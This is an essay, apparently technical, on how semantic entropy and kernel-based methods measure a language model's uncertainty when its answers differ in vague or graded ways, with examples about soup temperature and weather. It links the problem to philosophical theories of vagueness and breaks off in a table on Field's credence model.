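Suppose someone asks a model how hot the soup was, and it answers "boiling" with probability 0.4, "hot" with probability 0.2 and "warm" with probability 0.4. A comparison rule that accepts small differences in meaning matches "boiling" with "hot" and "hot" with "warm", but not "boiling" with "warm", because that difference is too large. Any rule that accepts small differences but not large ones can produce chains like this. Philosophers who study vagueness have long worried about arguments that follow such a chain from end to end.

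Kuhn and colleagues' grouping procedure compares each new answer with the first member of every existing class, so how it groups the answers about the soup depends on which answer comes first. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) still describes semantic entropy as relying on comparison with existing classes.

If "boiling" comes first, it starts a class. "Hot" matches it and joins, while "warm" does not match it and starts a class of its own. The classes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the semantic entropy is

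−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats

If "warm" comes first, "hot" joins "warm" instead, and the entropy is again 0.67. But if "hot" comes first, "boiling" and "warm" both match it, so all three answers end up in one class and the entropy is zero, even though "boiling" and "warm" do not match each other.

The first answer sampled is "hot" in about a fifth of runs, and in those runs the score indicates that the model has no doubt. In most of the others, the score is close to 0.69, its maximum for two classes. Shuffling the same ten answers can move the score from one value to the other.

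Comparing each new answer with every member of a class, rather than only the first, would prevent the zero entropy. The result would still depend on order, because "hot" would join whichever neighbour it was compared with first. If "boiling", "hot" and "warm" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the entropy would be 0.61 if "hot" joined "boiling" and 0.69 if it joined "warm".

The procedure in *Propaganda AI* (2025) depends on the order of the answers in yet another way. When it reaches an answer without a class, it starts one and adds every later answer that matches that answer, including any that already belong to an earlier class. If the order is "boiling", "warm", "hot", "hot" first joins the class started by "boiling" and then moves to the one started by "warm".

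### A problem that seemed harmless

Kuhn and colleagues rely on transitivity in their main text to save comparisons, but they concede in an appendix that their classifier is slightly "soft" and sometimes matches answers that do not quite mean the same thing. Their relation is therefore not strictly transitive, so there is no unique set of classes and the result may depend on the order of comparison. They did not consider this a noticeable problem in practice, because the matches usually seemed clear-cut when they looked at the outputs, and they left it for future algorithms to improve.

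This is believable for their data, because most of the answers were names, dates and short phrases, and answers like "Edison" and "Thomas Edison" leave little room for chains of near-synonyms. But they don't report how often a different order changed a score. Checking this would require no new answers from the model, only reshuffling the old ones. Their claim also applies only to questions like the ones they used. Answers about the weather, the severity of a symptom or the tone of a letter contain many more words with near-synonyms.

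They were right to blame the classifier, because mutual entailment is transitive. A perfect judge of it would never match A with B and B with C but not A with C. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues later used for biographies requires only entailment in one direction and no contradiction, and it isn't transitive even when every verdict is correct. For example, "March 1879" matches "1879", and "1879" matches "June 1879", but "March 1879" and "June 1879" contradict each other.

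### The weather under different partitions

The looser rule also causes problems for the six weather answers, with the same probabilities as before. If a drizzly day is a rainy day and a rainy day is a wet one, then "rainy", "wet" and "drizzly" all match one another. "Cold and rainy" matches "rainy", "wet" and "chilly", but not "drizzly", because neither entails the other. "Sunny" matches none of the other answers.

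Even with a judge that makes no mistakes, the procedure can return three different entropies, depending on which answer other than "sunny" comes first:

- If it is "rainy" or "wet", the four wet-weather answers form one class and the entropy is 0.64. This happens 56% of the time.
- If it is "cold and rainy", that answer forms a class with "rainy", "wet" and "chilly", while "drizzly" is left on its own. The entropy is 0.73, and this happens 17% of the time.
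- If it is "drizzly" or "chilly", "cold and rainy" pairs up with "chilly" and the other three wet-weather answers form a class. The entropy is 0.86, and this happens 28% of the time.

The middle case is hard to defend, because it puts "rainy" with "chilly" but not with "drizzly".

A person sorting the answers by hand would avoid that result but would still have to decide where the core ends. The table gives five ways to do it. The last column shows how many equally probable answers would give each entropy.

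| Partition | Difference it ignores | Entropy | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rainy" with "wet", the rest alone | Rain or other wet weather | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| "Rainy", "wet" and "drizzly" together, the rest alone | Also how hard it rained | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| As above, but "cold and rainy" with "chilly" | Also rain, if the answer mentions cold | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| All four wet-weather answers together, the rest alone | How hard it rained, and cold if the answer mentions rain | 0.64 | 1.9 |
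| Everything except "sunny" together | Everything but good or bad weather | 0.33 | 1.4 |

Each row groups the answers in a way that is reasonable for some purpose, and the model's probabilities are the same in every row. Depending on the grouping, the probability is spread across four answers or mostly concentrated on one. An application that withholds answers with an entropy above 1 nat would withhold this one under the first two partitions and give it under the other three.

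Researchers have proposed several ways to handle such cases. Some assume there is a fact about where the boundary between meanings lies, and others choose a boundary.

### Treating bad matches as noise

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, assumes that every answer belongs to one true class and that the judge sometimes gets a pair wrong. The judge matches two answers with probability p if they have the same meaning and with probability q if they don't. Its verdicts form a network, with answers as points and matches as links, and the task is to recover the hidden classes from the links.

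Liu does this with spectral clustering, which turns the network into a matrix and uses it to give each answer a position, so that answers with many links between them end up close together. A standard algorithm then divides the positions into K clusters, and the result no longer depends on the order of the answers. Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting entropy approaches the entropy of the true classes as the number of answers, n, grows. If the classes are of similar size and the error rates stay fixed, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

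This is an improvement when the judge's mistakes are random. A judge that misses one paraphrase of "Paris" will probably recognise the others, and the method can use those links to correct the mistake. But a judge that tolerates small differences will repeatedly match "boiling" with "hot". Suppose ten answers consist of four "boiling", two "hot" and four "warm". If K is 2, the "hot" answers lie exactly halfway between the other two groups, so which group they join is arbitrary. The user also has to supply K or estimate it from the same verdicts. With K set to 1, 2 or 3, the entropy for the soup is 0, 0.67 or 1.05, so the choice of K almost entirely determines the result.

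The method also assumes that the judge confuses all pairs of different meanings equally often, whereas real judges are more likely to confuse close meanings. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, drop this assumption for the case of three hidden meanings. In their model, the judge matches an answer of meaning a with an answer of meaning b with probability

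q + Δ M(a, b)

The table M records which pairs the judge is more or less likely to match, and Δ sets how strongly its verdicts depend on meaning. The paper studies whether the entropy can still be estimated when the judge is so weak that even many answers do not reveal which answer has which meaning. It models this by letting Δ shrink as n^(−β), where n is the number of answers, so a larger β means a weaker judge.

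If the judge is equally good with every meaning, some method can recover the entropy as long as β is below 3/4. If the judge's errors depend on the pair, the limit falls to 2/3 for some tables M and to 5/8 for others. With the less favourable tables, two distributions over the three meanings can have different entropies but produce almost indistinguishable verdicts. Above the limit, no method works, even if the researcher knows every error rate exactly. These results concern very large samples and very weak judges, so they don't give a figure for ten answers and a good classifier. They do show that close meanings can make the entropy unrecoverable even when true classes exist.

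For near-synonyms, though, the main difficulty is deciding which matches are errors, and the researcher has to do this before knowing the error rates. To measure how often a judge wrongly matches "boiling" with "hot", someone first has to decide that the match is wrong. If it is, the three soup answers have three meanings and the entropy is 1.05. The noise model can correct a judge's errors only after someone has decided where one meaning ends and another begins.

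### Merging whole chains

Another approach is to accept every match and put two answers in the same class if a chain of matches connects them. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does this because a language model's similarity judgments may not be transitive. *VISTA* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about images, does the same with mutual entailment. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a toolkit for detecting errors in such models' answers, also does this but adds a filter to stop contradictory answers from merging.

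The result is always a proper partition and does not depend on the order of the answers. The soup answers have an entropy of zero whichever comes first. Under the looser rule, the weather answers have an entropy of 0.33 because "cold and rainy" links "chilly" to the rest.

The drawback is that one intermediate answer can join two answers that clearly differ in meaning. If "hot" is missing from the sample, "boiling" and "warm" stay separate and the entropy is usually close to 0.69. "Hot" is missing from about 11% of batches of ten answers but only about 1% of batches of twenty. Collecting more answers therefore tends to make the model look more certain, but only because the sample is more likely to include "hot".

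Chain merging also magnifies random mistakes. Suppose ten answers are split evenly between two quite different meanings. There are 25 pairs with one answer from each side, and a single false match merges the two classes. If the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly matching each pair, and its mistakes are independent, the classes merge about 40% of the time.

Merging answers by chains may do little damage on simple questions. McCabe and colleagues compared one person's sorting of answers with the results of several methods, including one that chains together answers whose numerical representations lie within a set distance of each other. On questions with several meanings, this method agreed with the person on 82% of pairs, compared with 84% and 85% for the entailment-based methods. It also used a different measure of closeness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chaining.

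Merging chains of answers places the boundary between groups at the first gap that no sampled answer bridges. That may be good enough in *Intent Factored Generation*, which uses it to measure how varied a model's writing is. It is hard to justify as a measure of doubt about content, since the gap depends on which answers happen to be sampled. *VISTA* also influences which answers are linked by telling its judge to ignore differences in detail and compare each answer's "core claim". This asks for a coarse comparison, but the judge still has to decide what belongs to the core.

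### Choosing the cut-off that predicts mistakes

Many grouping methods have an adjustable cut-off for how similar two answers must be to be grouped together. One way to set it is to try several values and keep the one that best predicts which answers are wrong. *HEDGE* does this automatically for one of its grouping methods, choosing the cut-off that gives the highest AUROC.

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) go further and tune their settings separately for each combination of model and question set. Their method represents each answer as a point and limits how far the answers in a class may lie, on average, from the most central one. They try limits from 0.10 to 0.50 and keep the one with the best average AUROC in cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hold back part of the data for testing. The best limit was stricter for Falcon-7B-Instruct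 than for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

So the same two answers to the same question could count as equivalent when one model gives them and as different when another does. This is sensible if the aim is to detect mistakes. But the meaning of the words does not depend on the model, so we cannot learn from the setting where their meanings differ.

The cut-off that best detects errors could separate answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a model writes "roughly 40" when its answer is unreliable and "40" when it is reliable. A strict cut-off that separated the two would predict mistakes well, even on questions where the exact figure made no difference. Raveendran and colleagues warn that merging different meanings makes the entropy too low and splitting paraphrases makes it too high, which presupposes a correct grouping. But their tuning selects the grouping that best predicts errors, whether or not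 it is correct. Tuning also requires questions with marked answers, and the chosen cut-off may not suit other questions.

### Reporting a range

If several partitions are reasonable, the software could compute the entropy of each and report the lowest and highest values. This requires labeling each pair as clearly the same, clearly different, or unclear, instead of just same or different. A partition is reasonable if it keeps together all pairs that are clearly the same and separates all that are clearly different.

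In the soup example, if "boiling" and "warm" are clearly different and the other two pairs are unclear, "hot" can join either neighbour or stay on its own, so the entropy is between 0.67 and 1.05. The standard procedure returns zero a fifth of the time, and chain merging nearly always does, but zero is outside this range.

There are 203 ways to partition six answers. In the weather example, if "rainy" and "wet" clearly mean the same thing and "sunny" clearly differs from every other answer, 15 partitions remain, with entropies from 0.33 to 1.38. If "rainy" and "chilly" also clearly differ, 10 remain, with entropies from 0.64 to 1.38. Narrowing this range further requires another decision about meaning, because the probabilities are already exact and more sampling from the model would not help.

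A range is less convenient than a single number because it cannot rank two questions whose ranges overlap, so it cannot produce an ordinary AUROC. But it can show when the choice of partition matters. If an application's limit is 1 nat and the whole range is below it, the partition doesn't affect whether the user sees the answer. If the range includes the limit, as in the weather example, the decision depends on where a boundary is drawn, which neither the model's probabilities nor the rules of the language determine.

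Unlike the noise model, a range does not assume that one partition is correct. Somebody still has to decide which pairs are clear, though, and the line between clear and unclear pairs is blurred too. Another possibility is to let classes overlap. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried something similar in 1928, when he wanted to recover qualities such as colours only from judgements that two experiences were alike in some respect. He formed groups in which every two experiences were alike, and let the groups overlap. For the soup, this would give one group of "boiling" and "hot" and another of "hot" and "warm". Because "hot" is in both groups, their probabilities add up to 1.2, and the entropy formula no longer applies.

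Goodman also found a flaw in Carnap's method that affects any method of grouping things by comparing pairs. Three things can each be like the other two without anything being common to all three. Any two of the descriptions "cold and rainy", "rainy and windy" and "cold and windy" share a claim, but no claim appears in all three.

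## Measuring closeness of meaning instead of sorting into classes

Sorting answers into classes requires a yes-or-no judgment about whether each pair means the same thing. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) object that sameness of meaning is a matter of degree. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god may answer "Olympia" or "Greece", which are neither the same nor completely different. The paper gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and calculates uncertainty directly from the similarities. In one version, uncertainty is the average distance between two answers, where distance is 1 minus similarity. Later methods replace the average with a kind of entropy.

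### From similarities to an entropy

Entropy applies to probabilities that add up to 1, which similarities don't do. The mathematician John von Neumann had dealt with a comparable problem in quantum mechanics, where the possible states of a system can partly overlap. His formula applies to a square table K, which here has one row and one column for each answer:

H(K) = −Tr(K ln K) = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Tr is the sum of the diagonal cells. The λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the table lies along each of several independent directions. If the diagonal adds up to 1, so do the eigenvalues, and they serve as probabilities in the formula.

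For two equally likely answers with similarity s, the table has 1/2 in each diagonal cell and s/2 in the other two, so its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Their entropy is 0.69 nats if s = 0, 0.33 if s = 0.8, and 0 if s = 1. If the answers fall into classes with similarity 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the non-zero eigenvalues are the class probabilities, and the entropy equals ordinary semantic entropy.

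In the soup example, a model answered "boiling", "hot" or "warm" with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose "hot" has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other answers, which have a similarity of 0.4 to each other. Each off-diagonal cell is the similarity of two answers multiplied by the square root of the product of their probabilities, and the entropy is 0.62 nats. This value does not depend on the order of the answers, whereas the procedure of Kuhn and colleagues gave 0 or 0.67 depending on which came first. A tiny change in one similarity also cannot move "hot" from one class to another, because there is no cut-off.

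Some chaining remains, however. If "hot" had a similarity of 0.9 to both "boiling" and "warm", those two would need a similarity of at least 0.62. Otherwise one eigenvalue would be negative and the formula would be undefined. A similarity function that never causes this problem is called a kernel, and any method below that uses von Neumann's formula needs one.

### Letting heat flow between answers

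Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach to language models in *Kernel Language Entropy*. They sample ten answers and use DeBERTa, the small classifier used for semantic entropy, to compare each pair in both directions. Entailment scores 1, "neutral" 0.5 and contradiction 0. The scores for the two directions are added, so the link between two answers has a weight from 0 to 2.

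These weights need not form a kernel, so the next step turns them into one. Imagine heating one answer and letting the heat flow along the links for a time t. The similarity of two answers depends on how much heat gets from one to the other. In symbols, W is the table of weights, D is a diagonal table of each answer's total weight, and

K = e^(−t(D − W))

The score is the von Neumann entropy of K, after K is rescaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. With t = 0.3, one of the default settings, ten answers that all entail one another score 0.15 nats, ten that are all neutral towards one another score 1.30, and ten that all contradict one another score 2.30, the maximum.

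Heat can also flow between two answers through a third. If the sample contains "March 1879", "1879" and "June 1879" once each, the two months have no direct link but get a similarity of about 0.08 through "1879". This is a much milder form of the old problem of chains.

Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on 60 combinations of model and question set, and it beat semantic entropy in most of them. For Llama 2 70B Chat, its average AUROC over five question sets was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the figures were 0.79 and 0.75. The advantage was slight for models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

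### Counting close neighbours

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, start from a different weakness of classes. The longer the answers, the more classes they tend to fall into, and when all ten land in different classes, discrete semantic entropy is always ln 10, whether the answers are nearly alike or wildly different. Their replacement needs neither classes nor eigenvalues:

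U = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp( f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ )

Here f is the similarity of two answers, n is the number of answers, and τ controls how strongly the closest answers dominate. An answer similar to many others has a large inner sum, which lowers U. With a suitable f, the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy, but in normal use its output isn't an amount of entropy and is meaningful only for ranking questions. For example, with τ = 1, ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten answers with nothing in common score −2.46.

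The ranking was good, with an average AUROC over five question sets of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for discrete semantic entropy. The heat version of Kernel Language Entropy did no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of the six models tested. This conflicts with the results of Nikitin and colleagues, possibly because they asked for complete sentences, while Nguyen and colleagues asked for answers that were as brief as possible, which left less room for small differences in meaning.

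Nguyen and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that Kuhn and colleagues used to mark answers. This choice is surprising because two answers that contradict each other can get a higher score than two that agree. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share three of their four words and have a similarity of 0.75, while "The capital is Paris" and "Paris" have a similarity of only 0.40. Yet in tests on summaries and translations, ROUGE-L did at least as well as similarities based on entailment or on a model's numerical representations of the sentences.

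So a method meant to improve on semantic entropy did best when it compared wording. This may be partly because Nguyen and colleagues also marked the answers to questions by word overlap, so wording could push the uncertainty score and the marks in the same direction. The formula itself seems to matter less, since changing τ from 0.1 to 100 left the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B between 0.830 and 0.832. At τ = 100, the formula should rank questions almost exactly as average word overlap does. But average word overlap scored only 0.79 in the same experiments, so something other than the formula must account for part of the gain.

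### Separating an unclear question from an ignorant model

"Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about teams or players. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use this example to introduce a method that divides uncertainty by its source. A second model, GPT-4o, first writes up to ten clarified versions of the question. The model under test answers each version ten times, and another program turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two answers with embeddings φ and φ′ have the similarity

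k = exp( −γ ‖φ − φ′‖² )

Walha and colleagues measure total uncertainty as the von Neumann entropy of all the answers pooled. They then compute the entropy of the answers to each clarification separately and call the average "epistemic" uncertainty, which they attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. They call the remainder "aleatoric" uncertainty and attribute it to the question. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the clarification about teams and "Yogi Berra" to the one about players, the entropy for each clarification is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

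The amount of this uncertainty depends on how similar the two answers are. With two clarifications, the same calculation as before gives 0.69 nats if a team and a player count as completely different, but only 0.33 if their similarity is 0.8, even though the question is equally ambiguous in both cases.

The method separated ambiguous from unambiguous instructions in AmbigInst, a synthetic test set, with an AUROC of 0.86 for both models tested. The best competing method reached 0.76 for one model and 0.70 for the other. On AmbigQA, a set of real questions, the new method scored 0.69 and 0.60. Its total uncertainty also predicted wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Phi-4, compared with 0.85 for semantic entropy. But semantic entropy used ten answers, while the new method used up to a hundred. A fairer comparison is with an earlier method that also uses clarifications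 but sorts the answers into classes, which scored 0.89. On Natural Questions, these two methods scored almost the same.

Having to choose the constant γ brings back some of the arbitrariness of a cut-off. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* found that contradictory answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 under a standard embedding program, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. With γ = 1, two such answers get a similarity of 0.84, so an even split between them has an entropy of 0.28 nats. With γ = 100, their similarity is practically zero and the entropy is 0.69, but two paraphrases with a cosine similarity of 0.98 then also count as almost entirely different. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) reports that Walha and colleagues used γ = 100 for AmbigInst, but it sets γ to 1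 throughout its own work. It interprets the result as variability among the responses to a particular set of clarifications, which need not match the true ambiguity of the question.

### Close answers that cannot both be right

Treating similarity as agreement can hide a model's doubt about content. "Paris" and "Madrid" are close in topic because both are European capitals, but at most one of them is the capital of France. "Chilly" and "rainy" are less alike, yet both can describe the same day. A model that hesitates between the two cities would therefore appear more certain than one that varies between the two weather reports, even though the first has doubt about content and the second may have none.

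Some papers make it easy to mistake related answers for answers that mean the same thing. Nikitin and colleagues say in a footnote that "similarity" can include any sort of relatedness, even between opposites such as "hot" and "cold". In their opening illustration, one model's answers include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", and they argue that it should get a lower uncertainty than a model whose answers are unrelated. That makes sense if the question asked for any great probability theorist. But if it asked who published the modern axioms of probability in 1933, only Kolmogorov is right, and a model split evenly between the two names has a 50% chance of being wrong.

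Their method is less vulnerable than their illustration, because a contradiction adds no weight to the link between two answers. With a perfect classifier, "Paris" and "Madrid" would have no link, and "chilly" and "rainy" would have a link of weight 1. Paraphrases would have a link of weight 2, so the method still counts compatible answers as a source of doubt. Methods that use embeddings or word overlap can still link contradictory answers.

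Similarity can even be a sign of conflict. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) looks at the tokens a model could have written at each point in its answer. If the model gives high probabilities to both "699" and "499" after "and $1,", the price is uncertain. If it gives high probabilities to both "an" and "the", only the phrasing is uncertain. To tell these cases apart, the method counts how often two tokens have the same neighbouring words on Wikipedia. Tokens with the same neighbours can replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory. It then applies von Neumann's formula to the scores for non-contradiction.

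This method's average precision was 78% when it flagged only the claims it rated most uncertain, catching up to a fifth of the errors, compared with 69% for the method that performed best overall. An obvious weakness is that synonyms can also replace each other. Dentan and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found that synonyms scored clearly higher for non-contradiction than other related words.

Graded scores can also reintroduce doubt about wording. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that an average distance rises with the variety of phrasing unless paraphrases are at a distance of exactly zero. Von Neumann entropy has the same problem. If a model gives ten paraphrases of "Paris", and each pair has a similarity of 0.9, the entropy is 0.50 nats. If it had instead written "Paris" five times and "Madrid" five times, with a similarity of 0.8 between the two, the entropy would be only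 0.33 nats, even though the model would be less certain of its answer.

### What a middling score measures

A similarity of 0.5 could be a degree of at least three things. It might measure how much of a core meaning two answers share, as with near-synonyms, in which case it depends on how finely someone describes the core. It might measure the overlap of their truth conditions, the circumstances in which each answer is true. Or it might measure how far they concern the same topic. These can come apart:

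| Answers | Shared core | Overlap of truth conditions | Shared topic | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drizzly", "rainy" | Large | Partial | Large | Yes |
| "chilly", "rainy" | Small | Partial | Moderate | Yes |
| "1879", "March 1879" | Large | Small | Large | Yes |
| "Paris", "Madrid" | Small | None | Large | No |

Overlap of truth conditions is the easiest to define. If a town has 40 chilly days and 30 rainy days a year, and 20 days are both, then 50 days are chilly or rainy and the overlap is 20/50, or 0.4. "Paris" and "Madrid" correctly get zero. But "1879" and "March 1879" share only 31 days out of 365, an overlap of 0.08, although the second entails the first. Even this measure is therefore a poor guide to whether two answers conflict.

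Even if the similarities are right, it is hard to say what the entropy is uncertainty about. In semantic entropy, each probability belongs to a class of answers, such as those that name Paris. In the example with "Paris" and "Madrid" at a similarity of 0.8, the similarity-based formula instead uses a probability of 0.9 for an equal blend of the two answers and 0.1 for the contrast between them. In quantum mechanics, these would be the probabilities of measurement outcomes. Nikitin and colleagues suggest thinking of each answer as a mixture of pure "semantic meanings", but a blend of "Paris" and "Madrid" cannot be true or false, so no one can have a credence in it.

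A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and an entirely dissimilar answer 0.1 also has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If both models are well calibrated and give their most probable answer, this one is wrong a tenth of the time, while the one split between Paris and Madrid is wrong half the time.

The von Neumann entropy has a clear meaning as a measure of variety. *The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows an idea from ecology and raises e to the power of this entropy, which gives an effective number of distinct items in a collection. An entropy of 0.33 nats corresponds to about 1.4 distinct answers. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) lists the same formula among measures of data set diversity. Neither use requires the items to be rival answers to a question.

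Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, offer a way to give the similarities a meaning. They define S(y′, y) as how useful answer y′ would be to the user if y were the correct response. If S runs from 0 to 1, the uncertainty is the smallest loss the model can expect, by its own probabilities, when it picks the best available answer:

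R(x) = min over y′ of Σ p(y | x) (1 − S(y′, y))

If the earlier similarities measure usefulness, the best answer for the soup is "hot", with an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.28 for either "boiling" or "warm". For someone who needs to know the capital of France, "Madrid" is useless if the answer is "Paris", however close the topics are, so when the probability is split evenly between the two, either answer has an expected loss of 0.5.

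This approach also handles a case in which semantic entropy fails badly. Suppose a model is certain of its answer but adds different supporting facts each time. Few of its responses entail one another, so semantic entropy is high, but if the user cares only about the answer, the expected loss is zero. The expected loss can also be tested against the loss that actually occurred. However, someone has to specify what the user needs. The result is also a forecast of how useful an answer will be, which differs from credence in a proposition whenever a slightly wrong answer is nearly as useful as the right one.

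### Predicting mistakes as the only test

Defenders of graded scores can reply that these objections don't matter as long as the scores flag answers that are likely to be wrong, as they are meant to. Wang and Holmes concede that their measure, though better motivated, may not do this better than rules of thumb, especially if the model's probabilities are very inaccurate.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* compared graded scores with classes, using the same comparison rule for both. Over 18 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.756 for Kernel Language Entropy, which uses graded scores, and 0.726 for semantic entropy, which uses classes. Grading helped, but much less than improving the comparison rule did. Lin and colleagues had also found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of formula.

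They also found a reason not to replace similarity with compatibility altogether. When they asked a model why the plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, its ten answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Hardly any of the answers contradict one another, so a score based on contradictions indicated little uncertainty. A score based on entailment correctly indicated high uncertainty, and in their experiments it predicted errors better overall. A model tends to repeat an answer it has learned well, so unrelated answers suggest uncertainty even if all of them could be true.

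*SAGE* (2026) extracts the final answer from each response and combines a graded similarity score with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the final answers match, before applying von Neumann's formula. This should lower the similarity between "Paris" and "Madrid", but it depends on the kind of judgement that graded scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

A score that ranks answers well is enough for an application that only decides which answers to send to a human for checking, but not for a user who wants to know how sure the model is. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC cannot show that a score of 0.33 nats means the same amount of doubt on two different questions. A score may also predict errors for reasons that do not carry over to new questions, as the success of word overlap suggests.

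Testing whether a score predicts errors also requires deciding when two answers mean the same. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers test their scores against correctness, which different papers define differently. To judge correctness, Nikitin and colleagues asked another language model whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one, and allowed only "yes" or "no". If the expected answer is "Olympia" and the model being tested says "Greece", the marking model has to classify the two as the same or different, which the graded score does not require.

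## Borderline cases: what half-confidence in a vague claim is

Someone who hasn't tasted the soup can be half-confident that it was hot, and so can someone who measured it at 50 degrees. More information about the soup would help only the first person. Sorting answers into classes and grading their similarity both assume that a model can be more or less sure of each answer, and vague answers put that assumption in doubt.

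Suppose Tek is exactly 1.80 metres tall, which makes him borderline tall. A speaker who knows his height and the heights of the people around him gives "Tek is tall" a confidence of 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 dictionary entry as the first official discussion of such cases. Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to unsettled habits of language rather than ignorance. Philosophers disagree about what the 0.5 measures, and on some theories the speaker should not have given it.

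### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that "tall" has an exact boundary which we cannot discover. Crispin Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes them as denying that there is any real indeterminacy between the red and the non-red or the bald and the non-bald. Their best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On this view, the 0.5 is an ordinary credence about where the boundary lies. If h is the lowest height that counts as tall, then

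credence(Tek is tall) = credence(h ≤ 1.80 m)

and all the usual rules of probability apply.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Hartry Field sets out Williamson's main argument, which can be applied to Tek: Either Tek is tall or he is not. If he is tall, it is a determinate fact that he is tall. If he is not, it is a determinate fact that he is not. So there is a determinate fact about whether Tek is tall. Each step seems acceptable, but the same steps would prove that there is a fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream.

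Field finds the conclusion impossible to believe. Physicists distinguish questions whose answers nobody can reach, such as some about the inside of a black hole, from questions that have no answer. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. According to epistemicism, whether Tek is tall is a question of the first kind, with an answer that nobody can reach.

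Some epistemicists reply that knowledge of the black hole is only physically impossible, whereas the concepts involved rule out knowing whether Tek is tall. Field answers that they cannot consistently say this. If there is a fact about which heights are tall, our failure to detect it is our own limitation, and nothing in the concept of tallness rules out a being that could detect it. This seems right, but it shows that epistemicism is strange, not that it is false. Epistemicism keeps the standard rules of logic and probability, while most of the alternatives have to change one or the other.

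### Many acceptable boundaries

Supervaluationists think that there are many acceptable ways to make "tall" precise, such as "at least 1.78 metres" and "at least 1.82 metres". They call these precisifications or sharpenings. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If Tek is a borderline case, "Tek is tall" is neither true nor false, but "Tek is tall or Tek is not tall" is true because it is true on every sharpening. "This patch is red or orange" can likewise be true of a patch on the border between the two colours. Rosanna Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, counts this as an advantage, since people readily agree with such sentences.

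None of this yields a number, so some supervaluationists use the share of acceptable sharpenings on which a sentence is true. If half of them set the threshold for "tall" at or below Tek's height of 1.80 metres, "Tek is tall" gets 0.5. Suppose Tim is 1.79 metres tall and "Tim is tall" gets 0.4. Every sharpening that makes Tim tall also makes Tek tall, so "Tim and Tek are both tall" gets 0.4 and "Tim is tall and Tek is not" gets 0, as it should.

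These shares are not degrees of truth, because a sentence with a share of 0.5 is still neither true nor false. Keefe regards them as a tool that sometimes helps describe what people believe. She doubts that people always have an exact degree of belief, since when asked about a borderline case they may say they don't know, avoid the question or call the man "tallish".

The main objection is that the theory is circular. If an acceptable sharpening is one that gives the correct boundary, there is only one, as epistemicism holds. If it is one that is not determinately incorrect, the theory explains indeterminacy by appealing to what is determinate. Field sees no way to avoid this circularity, but he thinks it is unreasonable to demand a definition in simpler terms, since nobody can give one for "not" either. He instead proposes to explain how treating a question as indeterminate affects a person's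 beliefs.

### Credences that add up to less than 1

In Field's model, a person's credences in a claim and in its negation can add up to less than 1. Write DA for "it is determinate that A". The model starts from an ordinary probability function P and defines the person's actual degree of belief Q as

Q(A) = P(DA)

P is only a device for constructing Q. Suppose it gives probability q₊ to "Tek is determinately tall", q₋ to "Tek is determinately not tall" and q₀ to neither. These three add up to 1, so

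Q(tall) + Q(not tall) = q₊ + q₋ = 1 − q₀

The shortfall, q₀, measures how strongly the person believes that the question has no determinate answer. "Tek is tall or Tek is not tall" still gets probability 1, because it is a truth of logic. So Field keeps classical logic but gives up the rule that the probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up to the probability that one of them holds.

The same 0.5 can now belong to quite different states of mind:

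| Speaker's opinion of Tek | Q(tall) | Q(not tall) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly borderline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
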